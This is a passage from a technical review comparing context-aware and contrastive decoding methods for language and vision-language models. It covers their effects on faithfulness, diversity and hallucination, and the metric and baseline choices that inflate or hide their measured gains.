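| Jiang and colleagues | Llama3-8B, base | 1 | 31.6 → 14.8 |
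| Jiang and colleagues | Llama-2-13B, base | 1 | 46.5 → 30.4 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Llama3-8B, instruction-tuned | 1 | 31.1 → 21.2 |
| Shihab and colleagues | Llama3-8B, instruction-tuned | tuned | 41.2 → 42.1 |

*Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports a small gain, from 32.5 to 34.0.

Contrast strength explains part of the disagreement. Jiang and colleagues fixed α at 1 for their main comparison, whereas Shihab and colleagues tuned every method on validation data. If a strong contrast hurts, tuning will lead to a weak one, and the result will stay close to ordinary decoding. In the sweep above, α = 0.25 is almost harmless for Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B, but not for the other two models.

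The best strength also depends on what the test counts as success. Ho, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping the Document, Not the Model*, used passages stating falsehoods that the models resisted, such as that the BBC develops macOS, and counted an answer as a success if it conveyed the falsehood. Here the best strength for CAD was α = 2, twice the value Jiang and colleagues used.

Instruction tuning helps somewhat, presumably because it teaches a model when a short answer is complete. With CAD, the instruction-tuned Llama3-8B lost about 10 points on Natural Questions, compared with 17 for the base model. The instruction-tuned model's score on the agreement set still fell from 89.8 to 53.3.

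The measured loss also depends on the scoring metric. Exact match gives a run-on answer no credit, even if it begins with the right word. F1 gives partial credit, so "Sudan has the most pyramids of any country in the world" scores 0.2 when the expected answer is "Sudan". For the base Llama3-8B on Natural Questions, CAD cut exact match by 53% but F1 by only 36%, from 47.7 to 30.7, so some of the lost answers were probably correct but too long. Answer length doesn't explain the drop for Mistral-7B, whose F1 fell by 55%, nearly as much as its exact match.

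Exact match can also overstate CAD's benefit. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B answers in full sentences, so its exact match on Natural Questions was only 0.9% under ordinary decoding. CAD raised this fivefold, to 4.6%, but raised F1 only from 18.2 to 20.3. A likely reason for the difference is that contrast cut some of the sentences short.

Shi and colleagues also used a base model, greedy decoding and α = 1, so their result remains hard to reconcile with the others. LLaMA-30B started with a low score, which left more errors for the passage to correct. The prompts and the rules for ending an answer may also have differed. No study has varied these factors one at a time. Lee and colleagues found a milder loss of 2.1 points on ordinary passages, which is probably a better guide for recent instruction-tuned models than either extreme.

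### Faithfulness against diversity

Tasks such as dialogue and product descriptions need text that is both accurate and varied. *IFDID* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2022) describes a trade-off between the two. Beam search and ordinary sampling gave dull text that kept to the input, while methods that promoted chosen words gave livelier text that strayed from it. *IFDID* first raises the probabilities of selected words, then keeps only tokens whose information content lies within a set distance of the entropy. In the World Cup example, the entropy of p_ctx is 1.01, and the three tokens carry 0.80, 0.92 and 1.90. With a limit of 0.5, "two" and "three" pass and "other" does not. The filter favours typical words without checking them against the evidence.

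Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, measured the trade-off between diversity and faithfulness in conversations where each reply draws on a supplied sentence from Wikipedia. They varied the temperature and the nucleus sampling cutoff, and scored faithfulness with a trained classifier called Critic. More random sampling produced more distinct word pairs and less copying, but less faithful replies.

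Their own method, DoGe, switches between memory and the supplied sentence. At each step:

1. It runs the model with and without the sentence.
2. It computes a confidence score for each run, √( p_max / (H + 1) ) − γ, where p_max is the highest probability, H is the entropy in bits and γ is a threshold.
3. If the score without the sentence is above zero, or if the sentence lowers the score, the method hides the sentence and generates more freely from memory.
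4. Otherwise it uses the sentence, and favours candidate tokens that attend to it.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-chat on familiar topics. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Distinct-2 | Critic | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 40.3 | 31.5 | 87.0 |
| Beam search | 41.9 | 42.8 | 87.5 |
| Nucleus sampling | 44.6 | 25.3 | 81.5 |
| Contrastive decoding | 52.6 | 26.4 | 79.5 |
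| DoGe | 49.6 | 43.9 | 87.5 |

DoGe's output is nearly as diverse as that of contrastive decoding, without the loss of faithfulness. DoGe is only slightly more faithful than beam search overall, and on unfamiliar topics beam search scored slightly higher, at 43.7 against 43.2. Beam search was also both more diverse and more faithful than greedy decoding, so the trade-off between diversity and faithfulness comes mainly from randomness and does not hold for every pair of methods.

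The remedy's weakness is its confidence score. In the World Cup example, leaving out γ, the score is 0.57 without the passage and 0.43 with it. Because the passage lowers the model's confidence, DoGe hides the passage and most likely outputs "two". Yang and colleagues also treat every faithful reply as factual, which holds only if the supplied sentence is true.

*Breaking the Trade-Off*, a later paper with the same goal, proposes a method called CoDe and tests it on FaithDial, another dataset of conversations based on supplied knowledge. With CoDe, a 3-billion-parameter model surpassed larger ones on several measures, including diversity and coherence. Five annotators also compared CoDe's replies with those of other methods for naturalness, creativity and faithfulness, and found them significantly more faithful than those of all the baselines. CoDe's advantage for short answers is modest.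 It averaged 41.1 on three question-answering tests, compared with 40.5 for CAD and 37.9 for greedy decoding.

### How copying raises faithfulness scores

Copying is the easiest way for generated text to agree with a passage. An entailment model will nearly always accept a copied sentence, because a sentence implies itself, but it may wrongly reject an accurate paraphrase. FActScore and citation recall share this bias when they use an entailment model to check whether a claim is supported. A system can therefore raise its score by copying more, without interpreting the passage any more accurately.

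Yang and colleagues call this shortcut knowledge copying, and describe replies that insert part of the source where a person would have responded to the conversation. Several of the decoding methods directly encourage copying. Context-Fidelity Boosting raises the scores of words that occur in the passage, and CAD raises the scores of words that the passage makes more likely, which are often the same words.

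Copying does not guarantee a useful answer either. Llama3-8B's long sentence about Sudan would score as fully faithful, though the user wanted one word. If a user asks when a company went public and the system copies a sentence about its founders, the response is fully supported but does not answer the question. Some uses require exact quotation, such as the maintenance procedures CHyD was designed for. In other uses, a rise in faithfulness is more trustworthy if correctness also rises and overlap with the source does not.

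### Gains that come from greedy decoding

Research on models that describe images has raised a more basic doubt about contrastive methods. These models sometimes mention objects that are not in the picture. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) and self-introspective decoding (SID) are meant to prevent this. VCD subtracts the prediction made from a noisy copy of the image, and SID subtracts the prediction made from the image's least informative parts. Both use the plausibility constraint.

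Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that the constraint produces most of the improvement. In one example, a model asked whether a picture contained a phone gave "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. Random sampling would give the wrong answer, "yes", about once in eleven attempts. With β = 0.1, the constraint removes any answer with a probability below 9.1%. This leaves only "no", so sampling becomes greedy decoding and the subtraction has no effect on the answer.

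Averaged across nine combinations of model and question set, the constraint alone raised the accuracy of sampling by 1.4 points and VCD raised it by 2.0. The constraint thus accounts for about 70% of VCD's gain, somewhat less than the "nearly all" that Yin and colleagues claim.

They trace other gains to a shift toward answering "yes". Under greedy decoding, VCD raised LLaVA-v1.5-7B's accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6% on questions where the model had said "yes" too rarely. On questions where it already said "yes" too often, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Forcing a "yes" whenever the two answers were close raised accuracy on the first set to 89.6%, more than VCD did.

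Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, extended the criticism to free-form image descriptions. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an object absent from the image, so lower is better. Every method that uses the constraint has β = 0.1.

| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
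|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding was best on all three models. Bendre and colleagues also replaced VCD's adjustment with random noise of similar size, and LLaVA's rate fell from 57.2% to 51.4%. They trace the failure to the second prediction. Even with a noisy image, the model's internal state indicates fairly well whether an object is present, so subtracting the second prediction largely cancels this information.

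The criticism applies only partly to text generated with evidence. CAD as published has no plausibility constraint, and many of its tests use greedy decoding for both CAD and the baseline. The rise from 9.6% to 37.7% that Shi and colleagues found on NQ-Swap cannot come from reduced randomness, because neither run had any. The second prediction also differs for text. A noisy image still contains much of the picture, but removing the passage removes a false answer that the model could not have known, so that answer does not cancel. A correct answer that the model already remembers largely cancels, as in the basketball example.

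The doubt is stronger where the baseline is random sampling, as in Shi and colleagues' summarisation tests. NQ-Swap also has a problem similar to the "yes" problem. It always counts the passage's answer as correct, so any push toward the passage improves the score, just as a push toward "yes" helps on questions where "yes" answers are too rare.

The missing control is sampling with the plausibility constraint but no contrast, using the same model, passages and prompt. If CAD with the same constraint does no better, the contrast has added nothing. Where CAD uses greedy decoding, the right baseline is plain greedy decoding. Another run could shuffle the differences between the two sets of logits among the tokens that pass the constraint, which keeps the size of the adjustment but removes the information about which tokens to favour.

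The test set should also mix trustworthy and untrustworthy passages, so that a method cannot score well just by always pulling the text toward the passage. TriState-Bench comes close to this, with correct passages for two thirds of its questions and false ones for the rest. On this benchmark, CAD lowered Llama3-8B's overall exact match from 42.9% under greedy decoding to 14.6%, although run-on answers account for some of that loss.
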